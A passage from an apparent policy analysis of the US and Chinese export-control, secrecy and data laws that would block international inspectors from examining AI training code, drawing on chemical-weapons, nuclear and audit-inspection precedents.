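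However, an unlisted item can become controlled within hours. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Anthropic described an order to cut off every foreign national, "including foreign national Anthropic employees" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to HSF Kramer (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

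The legal basis for the order was disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised three times, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS lacked it. The department cited a rule on military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but its order covered foreigners from all countries. A customer with staff in Canada sued. An article in Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented, though the department has often used letters like this one to control chip exports.

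The episode matters more to inspectors than the list because it shows that even an inspector who only sent test questions to a model could lose access overnight, through a letter the government does not publish. A treaty that gave inspectors a right of access would have to stop the Commerce Department from using this power against them.

The November rule creates a different problem for shared facilities. It requires a license for advanced chips that go to a data center anywhere if the exporter knows the center will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, which puts the threshold at

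12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

A room for re-running samples could stay well below that. But the rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless they are for a company headquartered in the United States. If the United States and China built the neutral data center that Harack proposes in Singapore, it would need an American license for its chips.

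### Military and classified systems

The State Department controls weapons technology under separate rules. CustomsMobile's *§ 120.56* shows that a look or a conversation also counts as a release under these rules if it reveals technical data about a defense item. The rules are stricter about nationality, because a release counts as an export to every country whose citizenship the visitor holds or has ever held. The department's policy is to refuse such exports to China. Congress suspended licenses for arms exports to China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, though the president can end the suspension by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest.

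Classified information is even harder to share. Executive Order 13526 of 2009 allows a person to see it only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a secrecy agreement, and they need it for their work. A 1995 order reserves ordinary clearances for US citizens. The government can decide to share classified information with another government, but a company cannot.

The 2009 order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. It therefore doesn't cover company secrets such as a developer's ordinary training code, though it could cover a version of the model built for an intelligence agency.

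### What Chinese law protects

China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, protects matters that affect national security and interests and that officials have classified through a legal procedure. It lists subjects including defense, diplomacy, economic development, and science and technology. If an organization is unsure whether something is secret, the state secrecy authorities decide. The revision also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. An AI company with government customers may therefore not know in advance which of its records an inspector could see.

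Foreign inspectors without immunity could also be arrested in China for gathering evidence about a data center. Since 2023, the country's Counter-Espionage Law has defined spying to include obtaining documents and data that concern national security, even if they are unclassified.

Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement agency without official approval. Companies can be fined up to 5 million yuan for serious violations. It is unclear whether an international AI inspectorate would count as such an agency. The same article requires officials to handle foreign requests under China's treaties, so an agreement could provide the approval. Separate rules require a government security assessment before "important data" leave the country, and regulators treat viewing the data from abroad as a transfer.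 Remote monitoring might therefore require an assessment that an on-site inspection would not.

In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) invited comments until November 15. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data. It would also prohibit exports of AI agents that serve defense, core government work or critical information infrastructure, and of technology for generating malicious code with AI. If a treaty restricted AI for cyberattacks, its inspectors would need to examine technology whose export China would prohibit.

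Other technologies would need a license. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports a restriction on models with more than 2 trillion parameters, four times the size of the model in the earlier example. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and future open-source releases would get automatic licenses.

A ministry spokesperson quoted in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) said the test for an export is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad would count. Answering foreign customers' questions through an API would not, so a foreign evaluator could test a Chinese model from abroad, which the June order briefly stopped foreigners from doing with Anthropic's.

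The ministry promised easier treatment for joint research, work on international standards, and cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, but it did not mention inspections. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the technology, the recipient and the intended use before a transfer. The announcement lists three events that require registration: transferring ownership of the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and a foreign takeover of its owner. An inspector reading code inside China fits none of these, but the ministry can add other events by notice.

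### The same request in two data centers

Suppose a Chinese citizen who works for an international inspectorate in Vienna asks to read the training code for a commercial model in an American data center, and an American colleague makes the same request in China. No AI treaty is in force. The table lists the permissions each would need.

| Step | Chinese inspector in the United States | American inspector in China |
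|---|---|---|
| Enter the building | A visa and the owner's consent | A visa and the owner's consent, and in practice the government's |
| Read commercial training code | Probably no export license, unless the code contains listed technology or BIS has sent the owner a letter | Confirmation that the code is not a state secret or a work secret |
| Read code made for the military | State Department approval, which policy rules out, and a government decision to disclose anything classified | Approval under state secrecy and military rules |
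| Take notes to Vienna | An export check for Austria, then one for each foreign colleague who reads them | A technology license if the draft list applies, a security assessment for important data, and perhaps approval under Article 36 |

In the United States, the main legal barrier to reading commercial code is that the owner can refuse for any reason. An inspector has no right to enter, and the government has no general power to force a company to admit one. Even if the company agreed, the Commerce Department could still intervene by letter.

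The Chinese inspector could not rely on the license exception for cooperating governments. eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* extends that exception to civilian international bodies only if every member is on a list of cooperating governments. China is not on that list, so an inspectorate that China had joined would not qualify.

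In the Chinese case, more depends on officials' judgment. The example model has 500 billion parameters, so the draft controls would not restrict it by size, but only the authorities could decide whether the company's code was secret. The American inspector might be allowed to read the code on site but not to take notes home, which would leave the inspectorate relying on one person's account.

If either developer had published the code, the inspector could read it anywhere, because both countries exempt public technology. But even the Chinese developers that publish their weights seldom publish everything an inspector would want, such as the full training data.

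### Exceptions that governments wrote for inspectors

A US license exception solves the deemed-export problem for chemical weapons inspectors. It lets the OPCW's foreign staff receive controlled technology at an inspection site by looking at equipment or talking to employees. It also covers their later use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the U.S.," and so deals with what inspectors remember more directly than any other rule described here. It does not generally bar Chinese inspectors, but it excludes most military technology for them. The exception applies only if confidential business information stays strictly protected.

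The IAEA's exception is narrower. It covers equipment and software sent to the agency for its work, but not technology that its inspectors see. Much of that technology falls under the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead of BIS. An AI agreement would do better to copy the chemical version, since AI inspectors would be looking for information rather than material. BIS could write such an exception by regulation. Its November rule took effect three days after it was filed.

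Congress also kept some legal obstacles to inspection on purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The treaty gives hosts managed access during challenge inspections but no right to refuse them, so a president who used this power would put the United States in breach. No country has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to decide whether to refuse one, but the power gives other countries an argument for claiming the same privilege.

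The Senate also insisted that no sample collected in the United States go to a foreign laboratory, and the license exception accordingly excludes samples. The digital equivalent of a sample would be a copy of a log or a piece of code, which senators would probably also want kept in the country. This favors Cankaya's sealed room in the owner's data center over a shared center abroad.

The OPCW refuses liability for harm that its inspectors cause, but the 1998 law also lets a company sue the US government for that harm, including the taking of its property without compensation.

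The US Additional Protocol with the IAEA, in force since 2009, contains a broader exclusion. The United States accepted the standard text but may withhold access to "activities with direct national security significance", and to places and information connected with them. It decides for itself what qualifies. The IAEA lost little by this exclusion, because the United States, as a recognized nuclear power, did not have to accept inspections. Between two AI powers, the same wording would let each side exempt its most important military systems.

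### The settlement on Chinese auditors

The best evidence that Chinese secrecy law can accommodate foreign inspectors comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges, but for more than a decade China kept it from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing state secrets and sovereignty. Article 177 of China's Securities Law bars foreign regulators from investigating directly in China and anyone there from sending them securities records without approval.

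In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which would bar American trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row, a period Congress later cut to two. In August 2022 the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. By the board's account, it could choose any firm and any audit, see complete, unredacted records, keep what it needed, and question staff directly. Inspectors could view some material, such as personal data, but not copy it.

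The Chinese regulator described the same agreement differently, saying that the Americans would get the records through Chinese authorities, who would also take part in the interviews. Both descriptions may be accurate, and the difference let each government defend the deal at home.

More than 30 inspectors then worked in Hong Kong for about nine weeks. In December 2022 the board announced that it had complete access for the first time. In May 2023 it reported serious faults in seven of the eight audits it examined at two firms, which suggests that the access was real.

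This is encouraging for AI, since China opened records that its laws had protected for years, and it did so without repealing those laws. But the threat behind the settlement was unusually strong, because Chinese companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could have lost their American listings. Some of the most sensitive companies may also have avoided inspection. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A Chinese AI developer that serves the military could not leave an AI treaty so easily, so Beijing would have to exempt it or let inspectors in. Audit records also reveal much less about how to build a product than training code does.

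### Which barriers a treaty could remove

A treaty with implementing laws could remove most of the barriers around commercial systems. The United States could copy the chemical license exception, bar the Commerce Department from using letters to block inspectors, and compensate companies for leaks. China could approve transfers to the inspectorate in advance, as Article 36 allows, and add inspections to the activities that get automatic licenses. Both countries could give inspectors immunity from spying charges for their official work.

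No treaty can override the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. When the Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty, it required a warrant whenever an owner refused consent. A routine inspection requires only an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant under a neutral inspection plan. A challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause, and an accusation that rested on secret intelligence might not meet that standard in court. Congress could avoid many of these disputes by making consent to inspection a condition of buying large numbers of advanced chips.

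Exemptions for military secrets look much more settled. The United States kept them when it joined the chemical and nuclear inspection systems, and China's draft would prohibit exports of defense AI. The United States also seems committed to keeping China from training the most advanced models, although the rules change often. It has tightened chip controls under presidents of both parties since 2022. A license exception that let Chinese inspectors read frontier training code would undercut that effort, so Congress might well reject it even if it supported the rest of the agreement.

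The filters described earlier would avoid part of this conflict. An inspector who learns only that a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP receives no technology or source code, so the deemed-export rules would not seem to apply. Secrecy laws can still apply, because a single fact can be classified. If a government treats the size of a military cluster as secret, even a yes-or-no answer about it needs official permission.
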